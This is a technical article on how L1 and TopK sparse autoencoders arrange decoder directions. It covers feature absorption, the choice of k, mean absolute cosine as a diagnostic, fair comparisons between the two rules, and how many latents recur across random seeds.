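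Hierarchies are the exception. Dorrell's example is a "labrador" latent that fires only when a "dog" latent does. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so M is zero and the inequality fails at every cosine below 1. An ideal L1 dictionary therefore won't keep both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on every dog, however the network arranges the two features. It can instead replace the hierarchy with categories that don't overlap, either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by keeping a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors, which is absorption.

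A latent's direction can also tilt towards a feature that has no latent of its own. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the "dog" direction must include a little of the "labrador" direction, even if the network stores the two at right angles.

### Absorption and the cosines it leaves

Absorption results when the move above is carried all the way. Suppose the parent and child features are perpendicular unit vectors, both present with strength 1. With separate latents, the L1 penalty is 2. If the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent, the penalty becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the parent's latent is inactive, and the child's latent has a decoder direction whose cosine with the parent feature is 0.71.

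Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who named the phenomenon, prove that absorption lowers the L1 loss without harming reconstruction. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder columns, so the cost when both features are present falls from 2 all the way to 1. With unit-length columns the saving is smaller, but the conclusion holds. (The term has a second use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to almost the reverse case, where a shared parent direction replaces the children's, and they work with a penalty on the number of active latents.)

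Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four latents. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then let one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, without changing how often it occurred. The common feature's latent kept its direction but stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent learned the sum of the two directions. The two independent features were unaffected. By the L1 penalties above, absorption reduces the pair's average total activation from 0.30 to 0.27, so a reduction of about 10% was enough to change the solution.

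Two variants gave partial absorption. In the first, the parent's strength varied slightly from input to input. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features were at strength 1, versus 1.00 when the parent was alone, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A combined latent can't adjust its two parts separately, so the parent's latent makes up the difference. The activations Chanin and colleagues report imply a cosine of about 0.62 between the combined direction and the parent.

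In the second variant, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the implied cosine was about 0.31. This result is harder to attribute to the penalty. Dorrell's inequality no longer rules out separate latents, because the child sometimes fires alone. When it does, the tilted direction causes a squared error of about 0.1. For each solo occurrence there are 19 joint ones, which together reduce activation by about 5.3 units. At the experiment's L1 coefficient of 0.00003, that lowers the penalty by only 0.00016. An SAE that had fully minimised its loss would have kept the features separate. Some of the absorption in trained SAEs may therefore come from imperfect training, and we can't assume that weakening the penalty would remove it.

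In language models the cosines are much smaller. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b, in which the main "starts with S" latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

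The small cosine fits the geometry. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, the combined direction has a cosine of a/√(a² + b²) with the parent. A cosine of 0.12 corresponds to a child about eight times stronger than the parent. The combined latent then adds only 0.06a more to the L1 penalty than the child's latent would alone, so absorption removes 94% of the penalty from the parent's latent. The pressure toward absorption is therefore strongest when the parent makes up the smallest part of the combined decoder direction.

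This makes absorption hard to find from the decoder alone. Chanin and colleagues report that absorbing latents typically have cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. In 2,304 dimensions, about 130 of this SAE's 16,000 latents would have a cosine of 0.05 or more with any chosen direction by chance, and the nearest would have a cosine of about 0.08. A cosine of 0.12 stands out if we already know which parent to look at, but not in a histogram of all pairs. Two children that absorb the same parent, and are otherwise perpendicular, have an even smaller cosine with each other. It equals the product of their cosines with the parent, which is 0.5 in the equal-strength case but only 0.014 if both cosines are 0.12. A more reliable sign of absorption is a parent latent that does not activate on inputs where the parent feature is clearly present.

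The Gemma SAE uses JumpReLU, so it shows that absorption matters in practice but not that L1 causes it there. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in L1 SAEs they trained on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Combinations without a hierarchy

Till's worry also applied to features that don't form a hierarchy. A toy experiment from the same year tested this with two pairs of features, like two shapes and two colours. Every input contained one feature from each pair. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, giving each pair its own axis and placing its two members in opposite directions. L1 SAEs were then trained on the two-dimensional activations.

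In the first version, the two active features always had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned the four diagonals, each a combination of one shape and one colour. This is hardly a failure, because every activation lies on a diagonal and nothing in the data distinguishes the original axes. The diagonals also give the lowest L1 penalty.

In the second version, the two strengths were independent, so the data filled a whole square. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. The L1 penalty explains this too, although the difference is small. For strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1.0 with four latents along the axes and 0.94 with four along the diagonals.

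In a third version, half or three quarters of the inputs contained only a single feature. More SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. Once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature, the L1 penalty is lower for latents along the feature axes than for latents along the diagonals. At 75%, it is 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. These calculations assume exact reconstruction, which the stronger penalties in the experiment wouldn't have allowed, but the gap is wide enough that poor optimisation seems the more likely reason some SAEs missed the features. Tiny SAEs in two dimensions may get stuck more easily than large ones, so we can't infer much from this about how often it happens in language models.

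### A check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the coexistence condition on the L1 SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training dataset. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. There were also no violations among the 77 million pairs that resulted from including rarer latents. Dorrell also searched sets of up to 100 latents and found no violations, but this search covered only the 25 latents closest to failing.

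The test does fail on other data. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, 146 pairs violated the condition at layer 4 and 22 at layer 6. Layers 7 and 9 had no violations and layer 10 had three, so the count doesn't depend only on distance from layer 8. Most of the layer 6 violations involve a single latent. At layer 8 this latent fires on some tokens near the start of a text, but at layer 6 it fires on all of them, so other early-position latents fire only when it does.

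Changing the text had similar effects. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fires almost everywhere, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fires, so two latents unrelated in training become parent and child. The test is therefore an easy way to notice that a dictionary no longer suits the data. The results are also a reason to collect activation statistics on text like the training text.

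The clean result on OpenWebText is weaker evidence for the theory than one might expect from 14 million pairs. A pair passes if the child fires at least once at moderate strength while the parent is off. For latents this sparse, passing means little more than that no latent fires only when another does. An L1 dictionary should have that property, but a dictionary trained another way might have it too, and Dorrell tested only L1 SAEs.

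The theory has limits, most of which Dorrell states. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. They also describe ideal activations, which an ordinary encoder can match only in special cases. One such case is when no two directions have a positive cosine, but real SAEs have too many latents for that to be possible. Finally, every step depends on a penalty on total activation, so none of the results carry over automatically to TopK, which doesn't penalize large activations more than small ones.

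## What to expect from TopK, and how the choice of k matters

TopK charges for slots instead of activation, and each input gets k of them. When slots are scarce, the SAE has a strong reason to add overlapping directions. When slots are plentiful, the loss barely depends on how the directions lie. (Calculations without a named source are again the author's own.)

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the data takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on 30%, 40% and 30% of inputs. The L1 penalty is lowest for an antipodal pair with the decoder bias at 1. TopK can use either that pair or a single latent with the bias at 0, since both reconstruct every value exactly with one slot. With BatchTopK, a slot that one input leaves empty can go to another, so the arrangement that is active on fewer inputs has a slight advantage. Here that is the pair, which is active on 60% of inputs, compared with 70% for the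 single latent.

### One slot in a plane

With k = 1, only one latent can be active for each point on the earlier circle of radius 1 around the decoder bias, where the m decoder directions are evenly spaced. The point with the largest error is again midway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/m from each. The active latent can match the point's component along its own direction but not the perpendicular component, so the squared error is sin²(π/m).

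| Directions m | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

When a TopK SAE can use only one active latent for a plane, going from 4 to 8 directions in that plane removes nearly three quarters of the average error. Under L1, the same change only lowers the penalty, and the reduction is small if the penalty is weak. Training therefore favors adding directions to the plane more strongly in this TopK case than under L1.

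TopK also makes crowding easier for the encoder. If each encoder vector equals its decoder direction, the latent at the smallest angle to the input gets the highest score, whatever the input's length. This avoids the problem a ReLU latent's fixed threshold has with long inputs. Extreme crowding makes the dictionary useless. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with latents, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

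### Two slots in a plane

With k = 2, an ideal encoder can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly from only three directions, provided that each gap between neighboring directions around the bias is less than 180 degrees. Non-negative combinations of two neighboring directions fill the wedge between them, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls a cone, and the three wedges cover the plane. The loss is therefore the same whether the gaps are 120, 120 and 120 degrees or 170, 170 and 20. L1 would strongly favor the first arrangement, which needs an average activation of 1.65 per input, compared with 7.3 for the second.

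A real encoder, which is linear and followed by TopK and ReLU, can't reconstruct the plane exactly from three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120 degrees to one another. In the wedge between d₁ and d₂, latent 1's activation has to fall to zero as the input approaches d₂, so its encoder vector must be perpendicular to d₂. In the wedge between d₁ and d₃, the same vector must be perpendicular to d₃. No nonzero vector in the plane can be perpendicular to both, because d₂ and d₃ lie on different lines.

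Two antipodal pairs avoid the problem. Latent 1's neighbours are d₂ and −d₂, which lie on the same line, so one encoder vector works on both sides. On any input, one latent from each pair has a positive score, TopK selects those two, and the reconstruction is exact. This holds even if the pairs aren't at right angles, so the loss still doesn't depend on the angle between them. TopK therefore favours antipodal pairs because of the encoder, which is a different reason from L1's.

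The reconstruction error with three directions depends on the encoder bias. If the encoder vectors point along the decoder directions and there is no encoder bias, the best scaling leaves an average squared error of 0.16. A positive encoder bias can reduce this to about 0.01, but only because every point on the circle has the same length.

All of this assumes that the decoder bias stays at the centre of the circle. TopK doesn't penalise distance from the bias, so the bias could also move outside the circle. From (−1, −1), two latents along the axes can reach every point (x, y) on the circle with activations of x + 1 and y + 1, and the two directions are not opposite. These activations sum to 2 on average, compared with 1.27 for two perpendicular antipodal pairs around the centre, so an L1 penalty would favour the pairs but TopK would not.

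In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) describe the encoder's limitation in general terms. A TopK encoder divides the input space into cells, one for each set of k latents it can select, and within a cell the SAE is a single linear map plus a constant. The cells form a power diagram, which assigns each point to its nearest centre after adjusting the squared distances by a weight for each centre. The most accurate scheme of this type would fit each cell separately, using the directions in which the data there vary most. An SAE can't do this because a latent keeps the same encoder vector and decoder direction in every cell where it is selected.

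Budd and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 points from three clusters in a plane. The SAEs had lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's mean, but higher error than also fitting one axis per cluster. The angle between two decoder directions can therefore be a compromise between cells and may not match the data in any of them.

### Which concepts each rule can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which inputs can activate a latent under each rule. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can be dedicated to one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires only when it ranks among the k highest-scoring latents for an input, so its inputs form a union of pyramid-shaped regions that widen with distance from the origin.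 This suits concepts that differ in direction. But TopK allows every input the same number of active latents, which amounts to assuming that all concepts fill the same number of dimensions.

To test the half-space prediction, Hindupur and colleagues placed clusters at different distances from the origin in a plane. No flat boundary could separate the clusters nearest the origin from the rest. They scored each latent by F1, which is high when the latent fires on most of a concept's inputs and on few others. ReLU and JumpReLU reached a perfect 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK scored about the same on both, and not especially well, so its more flexible regions helped less than the theory might suggest.

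The test of dimension, which gave a clearer result, used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error under 20% for nearly all of them. TopK also needed different values of k for different parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

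This suggests that the same k can be too large for one cluster and too small for another. At k = 30, the 6-dimensional cluster has more slots than it needs, so the loss hardly constrains the angles between its decoder directions. The 62-dimensional cluster has too few slots and benefits from extra directions. However, each input in these experiments belonged to just one cluster, which could use all k slots. In a language model, many features share the slots, so even a two-dimensional feature might get only one.

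### Too few slots

To test what happens to ordinary one-dimensional features when an SAE has too few slots, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the average number active at once, which they call the true L0, was two. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

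They then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting it at the correct solution so that a bad starting point couldn't explain a failure. It still moved away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 all gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, this component was negative, and at zero correlation there was no mixing. Mixing grew as the correlation strengthened and as L0 fell. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

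The larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared this mixed dictionary with the correct one, also limited to an L0 of 5, on 100,000 inputs. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the mixed dictionary and 4.88 for the correct one, so the SAE learned the wrong dictionary because it gives a lower loss, not because the optimiser failed. A researcher using the usual plots of reconstruction error against L0 would also reject the correct dictionary.

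Their proof shows why the correct dictionary isn't even a local optimum. Suppose latent i fires with strength mᵢ while feature j is present with strength mⱼ, but feature j's own latent isn't among the k that fire. Tilting latent i's direction towards feature j by a small amount ε recovers part of the missing feature and lowers the squared error by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. The tilt raises the error on other inputs, but only in proportion to ε², so the gain is larger when ε is small enough.

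This proof leaves out the biases, which affects the sign of the tilt. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the preferred tilt is negative for anti-correlated features, but because strengths are positive, only a positive tilt gives a gain when there is no bias. The proof also implies that independent features mix if they sometimes occur together, while the experiment at zero correlation showed no mixing. Adding a decoder bias resolves both discrepancies.

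### How much of another feature gets in

Budd and colleagues point out that once the encoder is fixed, finding the best decoder is ordinary least-squares regression. If a feature has no slot, the bias adds the feature's average amount, and each latent's direction corrects that average for the inputs on which the latent fires.

Suppose feature 0 has strength 1, occurs on 40% of all inputs but on only 20% of those where latent i fires, and never gets a slot. The bias supplies 0.4 of feature 0 everywhere. When latent i fires the right average is 0.2, so its direction gains about −0.2 of feature 0. (This assumes that latent i fires rarely. If it fires often, it also changes the best value for the bias.)

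```
latent i's direction:               fᵢ − 0.2 f₀,  length √1.04 ≈ 1.02
cosine with feature 0:              −0.2 / 1.02  ≈ −0.20
cosine of two such latents:         0.04 / 1.04  ≈ +0.04
```

Here fᵢ and f₀ are the perpendicular unit directions of the two features. Two latents that both fire less often when feature 0 is present have a slightly positive cosine. Two latents that both fire more often when it is present, with feature 0 occurring on 60% of the inputs where they fire, would have the same cosine. If one fires less often and the other more often, the cosine is −0.04. You therefore can't tell from the decoder alone whether a small positive cosine comes from shared positive or shared negative mixing.

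In Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.04 is about two standard deviations from the average for random directions, so no single pair would stand out. The average over all pairs can still reveal the problem if it is widespread. If all 32,768 latents of the example dictionary carried −0.2 of the same feature, the mean absolute cosine would rise from 0.017 to about 0.039. If only a tenth of them did, 1% of pairs would be affected, and the mean would rise by 0.0002.

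Negative mixing should be common in language, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature. They argue that this undermines steering, because adding such a latent's direction changes many features at once, possibly in combinations that the model never encounters. The negative of a feature's direction may also mean nothing to the model. They suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results with SAE steering, which is plausible, but they ran no steering experiments to test it.

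### Too many slots

When k is too high, the correct dictionary can still reconstruct everything, but so can many others. Suppose k = 2 and two features lie along the x and y axes. Decoder directions proportional to (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) have a cosine of −0.8, and the wedge between them contains every non-negative combination of the two features. A linear encoder can compute the required activations exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero, as it is with the correct directions. An input containing one feature now activates both latents, but TopK does not penalize this if the second slot would otherwise go unused. Under L1, replacing the correct directions with these would more than double the penalty.

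Toy experiments are consistent with this. The blog post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports an earlier model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, in which feature 0 tends to be active alongside all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed feature 0 into the latents for all the other features and gave it no latent of its own. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but neither SAE systematically mixed in feature 0. In a training run that lowered k from 10 to 2, the latents for rare features were the worst affected while k was too high, and those for common features were the worst affected once it was too low.

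In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature model, an L0 of 18 was too high but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 was too low and damaged all of them. Training can also undo the effects of a high L0 more easily. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. If k has to change during training, it is safer to start above the target and lower k gradually.

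Setting k too high can do more damage when the dictionary has many spare latents. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

| k | Features recovered | Reconstruction error |
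|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 23% | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.0106 |

Each feature was present on 5% of inputs, so only about one of the 22 was active at a time, and even k = 4 was higher than needed. The SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. Recovery also rose with sparsity in L1 SAEs on the same activations, from 15% at an L0 of about 15 to 77% at about 4. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to k, because mixed directions give lower error than correct ones when k is below the true L0, and error keeps falling as k rises above it while recovery gets worse.

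An SAE also adapts to the k it was trained with. Gao and colleagues changed k after training and found that reconstruction improved for values slightly above the original but became much worse beyond that. Raising k after training is therefore no substitute for training with a larger k. Training with two reconstruction losses, one at a low k and one at a high k, partly solves this problem. In the 20-feature model, combining k = 4 with k = 8 recovered every feature when the k = 8 loss had 20 times the weight of the k = 4 loss, but not when the weights were equal.

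### Using the mean absolute cosine to choose k

Real networks have no true L0 to compare against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the mean absolute cosine, which should rise when many latents mix in shared features. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When they placed the features in 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0.

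The right L0 also depends on dictionary width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Some mixing remained even at that L0, because the latents also had to represent the features that had no latent of their own. So a k that works for one SAE may be wrong for a wider or narrower SAE on the same layer.

For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values, using 500 million tokens and three random seeds per value. They compared the mean absolute cosine with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a simple classifier can recognise a property from only a few latents. The cosine had a clear minimum on layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, but on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b it rose sharply at low L0 and was nearly flat over a long range above that.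 In both models the elbow, just above the L0 values where the cosine jumps, was near an L0 of 200, where probing performance also peaked.

This agreement is the best evidence that the measure is informative about real SAEs. Low k could also raise the mean cosine by crowding directions into a few planes, as in the one-slot calculation. But crowding in a single plane barely changes the mean, so a large jump suggests more widespread overlap.

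A further comparison, using a billion tokens on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, tested JumpReLU alongside BatchTopK. At low L0, both had high cosines between decoder directions and did poorly on the probing tasks. The cosine was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, it rose much less for JumpReLU, which also did much better on the probing tasks than BatchTopK.

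Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the reason is that JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. In their toy model, JumpReLU's L0 stayed near the true value across a wide range of penalty strengths. BatchTopK has a single threshold, so some latents may fire too often and others too rarely. They see signs of this in the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750. When they projected inputs onto its decoder directions, most values were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests cleaner latents. But there was also a large group of strong projections that was absent at 200.

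Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they expect the same results because it is so similar to BatchTopK. That seems right when k is far too low, but plain TopK also has to give every input the same number of slots. In the five-feature model, an average of two features are active, and if the features were independent, 32% of inputs would contain three or more. Plain TopK with k = 2 can't give those inputs the extra slots that BatchTopK can, so correlated features should mix to some extent even when k equals the true L0. Raising k to cover the inputs with the most active features would leave spare slots on all the others.

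Some evidence from plain TopK suggests that an intermediate k works best. In Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 small, single latents first became better at predicting known properties as k increased, then became worse. At k = 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions, many latents were active on a large share of inputs, and removing a latent had less focused effects than at lower k. These results don't show how the decoder directions changed.

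Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is 200 to 250, but most public SAEs whose L0 they could find had a value below 100. This gap is a good reason to check an SAE with a low L0. It isn't enough to conclude that the L0 is wrong, because their sweeps cover only a few layers of two small models at one dictionary width, and the right L0 varies at least with width.

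They also acknowledge the measure's limits. A broad minimum, like the one on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, can't identify a precise L0, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low. It tracks probing performance less well at high L0, and they recommend using both the measure and probing where possible. The measure may be most useful for SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models, where labelled probing tasks may not exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize the cosine. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the curve is shallow near its minimum and the cosine takes many training steps to respond to a change in L0. For now, using the measure on a language model requires training several SAEs of the same width at different values of k.

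## Comparing L1 and TopK dictionaries fairly

In theory, L1 and TopK arrange decoder directions differently, but calculations and toy models don't tell us how large the difference is in a language model. Released dictionaries can't settle it either, because they seldom differ in the sparsity rule alone. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven types. The median TopK SAE among them had 100 latents active per input and the median L1 SAE had 354, so a difference in cosines between the two groups could come from L0 and have nothing to do with the rule. A fair comparison needs SAEs trained for the purpose. (Calculations without a named source are again the author's own.)

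### What to hold equal

Both SAEs should be trained on activations from the same model, layer and text, with the same scaling. Scaling is easy to overlook, but normalising the inputs to equal length for only one SAE would make crowding easier for that SAE's encoder, whatever its sparsity rule.

The dictionaries should also have the same width and be trained on the same number of tokens. A wider dictionary has closer neighbours by chance, and more latents available to add to a plane that already has four. Decoder directions usually start random, so an SAE trained on fewer tokens stays closer to the chance values and may look better spread than one trained on more.

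L0 is harder to match because you can't set it directly in an L1 SAE. The easiest way is to train the L1 SAE first, measure its L0 on held-out text, and then train the TopK SAE with k set to that value. Gao and colleagues made matched comparisons of reconstruction error, once with 32,768 latents in every SAE and once with an L0 of 128. Repeating the comparison at several L0 values helps, because a wrong k changes the arrangement by itself and the right L0 may differ between the two rules. TopK also reconstructs better than L1 at equal L0, so an L1 dictionary might have less overlap only because it leaves out more of the input. A second comparison at equal reconstruction error would reveal that.

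It is useful to add a BatchTopK SAE to the comparison. Like an L1 SAE, it lets the number of active latents vary from input to input, and like a TopK SAE, it doesn't penalize activations. If its dictionary resembles the TopK one, the L1 penalty is the more likely cause of the difference between L1 and TopK, but if it resembles the L1 one, the more likely cause is that TopK fixes the number of active latents per input.

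Each rule needs several random seeds, at the very least three, because with only one SAE per rule, ordinary variation between seeds can be mistaken for a difference between the rules.

A fair comparison must exclude dead latents from both dictionaries, using the same definition of "dead". In a sample of about 122,000 tokens, Zhang and Wang found almost no latents that never fired, but the share that fired on fewer than one token in 1,000 ranged from near zero to roughly 80%, depending on the type of SAE and the model. Their overlap analysis used only about 12,000 tokens. A latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens has an 89% chance of looking dead in a sample that small, although it would fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens. If one sparsity rule produces more rare latents than the other, a short sample removes more of its dictionary. The comparison should also report the number of live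 latents in each SAE, since SAEs of equal width may differ in this number.

The comparison should use signed cosines, because a dictionary with a thousand near-duplicate pairs and one with a thousand antipodal pairs can have the same histogram of absolute cosines. Most published measures, including the mean absolute cosine and the Babel function, can't distinguish these cases.

Finally, the comparison should group latents by how often they fire, with fixed boundaries such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of tokens. Suppose frequent latents have a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.5 and rare ones 0.2 under both rules. If 10% of the latents are frequent in one dictionary and 30% in the other, the averages are 0.23 and 0.29, even though both rules give the same value within each group. Overlap does vary between groups in practice. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their share of the total activation and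 counted pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter were in 1.64 times as many of these pairs as the average live latent.

### Handwritten digits

Costa and colleagues compared ReLU (the L1 type), JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained directly on the pixels of MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Each SAE had 1,000 latents and a target of 10 active. Measured by the Babel function, the ReLU dictionary was the most coherent of the four and the TopK dictionary the least. ReLU was also highest and TopK lowest when the comparison included only latents active together on an input.

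This may be because the ReLU SAE learns directions that look like whole digits, while the other three learn directions that look like pen strokes. Whole digits share many pixels, so their directions overlap. The L1 penalty also favors whole-digit directions. Suppose a digit consists of nine strokes that don't overlap, each of length 1, so the whole image has length √9 = 3. One latent for the whole digit can reconstruct it with an activation of 3, but nine stroke latents need activations that total 9. TopK doesn't penalize the larger total, and with ten active latents the SAE can use all nine strokes and reuse them in other digits.

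The comparison falls short of the protocol in two ways. Only TopK guarantees ten active latents, and Costa and colleagues note that the number may differ for the other three. The comparison also omits the signs of the cosines, which could matter even more. All four dictionaries contain a direction that looks like the negative of the decoder bias, and in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs its latent fires most often. If the bias resembles an average digit, this latent points away from most of the whole-digit directions and has large negative cosines with many of them. The Babel function takes its value from a single latent, so the ReLU score could partly reflect opposition to this one direction rather than crowding among the digits.

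There are also good reasons not to expect the same result in language models. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 1,000 latents make about 1.3 per dimension, compared with 14 in the Gemma example. Up to 784 of the MNIST directions could be exactly perpendicular to one another, but most directions in a language-model dictionary could not be. A thousand whole-digit templates also cover ten kinds of digit fairly well, whereas a language model's activation vector combines many unrelated features, and no SAE could store a template for every combination. L1 may still favour common combinations there, but we can't infer the size of the effect from MNIST. Costa and colleagues say in general terms that their findings carry over to four large vision models, with 25 latents per dimension, which weakens the objection about width but not the one about language.

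### Which latents return with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much of a dictionary depends on its random starting weights. They trained TopK SAEs on the same tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one using the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for the encoder vectors and the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

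Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained from different seeds on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight.

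On GPT-2, standard L1 SAEs and Gated SAEs (an L1 variant that decides separately which latents fire and how strongly) were both more stable than TopK SAEs, sharing more latents across seeds. Paulo and Belrose state that the difference between L1 and TopK persists when they control for sparsity, but they plot the L1 shares without giving the numbers. The figure they cite for L1, over 90%, comes from earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries. Comparing it with 42% would exaggerate the effect of the sparsity rule, because they found that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their latents.

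The shared fraction also rose with more training and fell with a higher k. The effect of k fits the earlier result that spare slots leave the angles between directions loosely constrained, since runs with different seeds can then learn different angles with almost no increase in loss. An L1 SAE that trained for longer than a TopK SAE, or had a lower L0, would look more stable for those reasons alone.

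Reusing a seed creates the opposite error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed. The similarity between latents in SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore be partly due to their shared initialization. Starting an L1 and a TopK SAE from identical weights could also make their latents more similar.

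This instability limits what one dictionary can show about a particular pair of latents. If each latent independently had a 42% chance of recurring, both members of a pair would recur 18% of the time; with a 30% chance, both would recur 9% of the time. An antipodal pair that looks important is worth looking for in a second and third seed before using it in an explanation. The latents that fire most often are the safest to interpret because they tended to recur in all nine SAEs, although many unshared latents also fired often.

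Unshared latents can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written explanation predicted its firing well, even though its cosine with the latent paired to it in the other SAE was only about 0.10. SAEs trained from different seeds seem to learn different selections of the available patterns.

Measures of the whole dictionary may vary much less between seeds than its individual latents do. Two seeds could place different latents in a plane and still produce the same distribution of cosines. But agreement between seeds doesn't show that an arrangement comes from the network. L1 favours an antipodal pair for data spread evenly around a middle value, whatever the starting point. L1's greater stability could mean that it recovers the network's features more reliably, or only that the penalty itself has a stronger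 effect on the arrangement.

### Overlapping features and lost latents

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the question. They chose how much the true directions overlap and counted how many of an SAE's latents stayed alive. Their artificial data used 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, each a mixture of its own random direction uⱼ and a direction v common to all of them:

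```
dⱼ ∝ √(1 − ρ) uⱼ + √ρ v
```

Here ρ is roughly the cosine between any two of the directions. Every input combined 16 of them, with strengths between 1 and 3. At ρ = 0, all the SAEs reconstructed the data about equally well, and TopK lost some latents. At ρ = 0.9 the results were very different:

| SAE | L0 | Dead latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 16 | 97.7% | 0.470 |
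| Elastic net | about 16 | 40.9% | 0.507 |
| TopK | about 32 | 96.5% | 0.547 |
| Elastic net | about 32 | 41.0% | 0.665 |

Plain L1 SAEs became very sensitive to the strength of the penalty, and swung between dense solutions and nearly empty ones.

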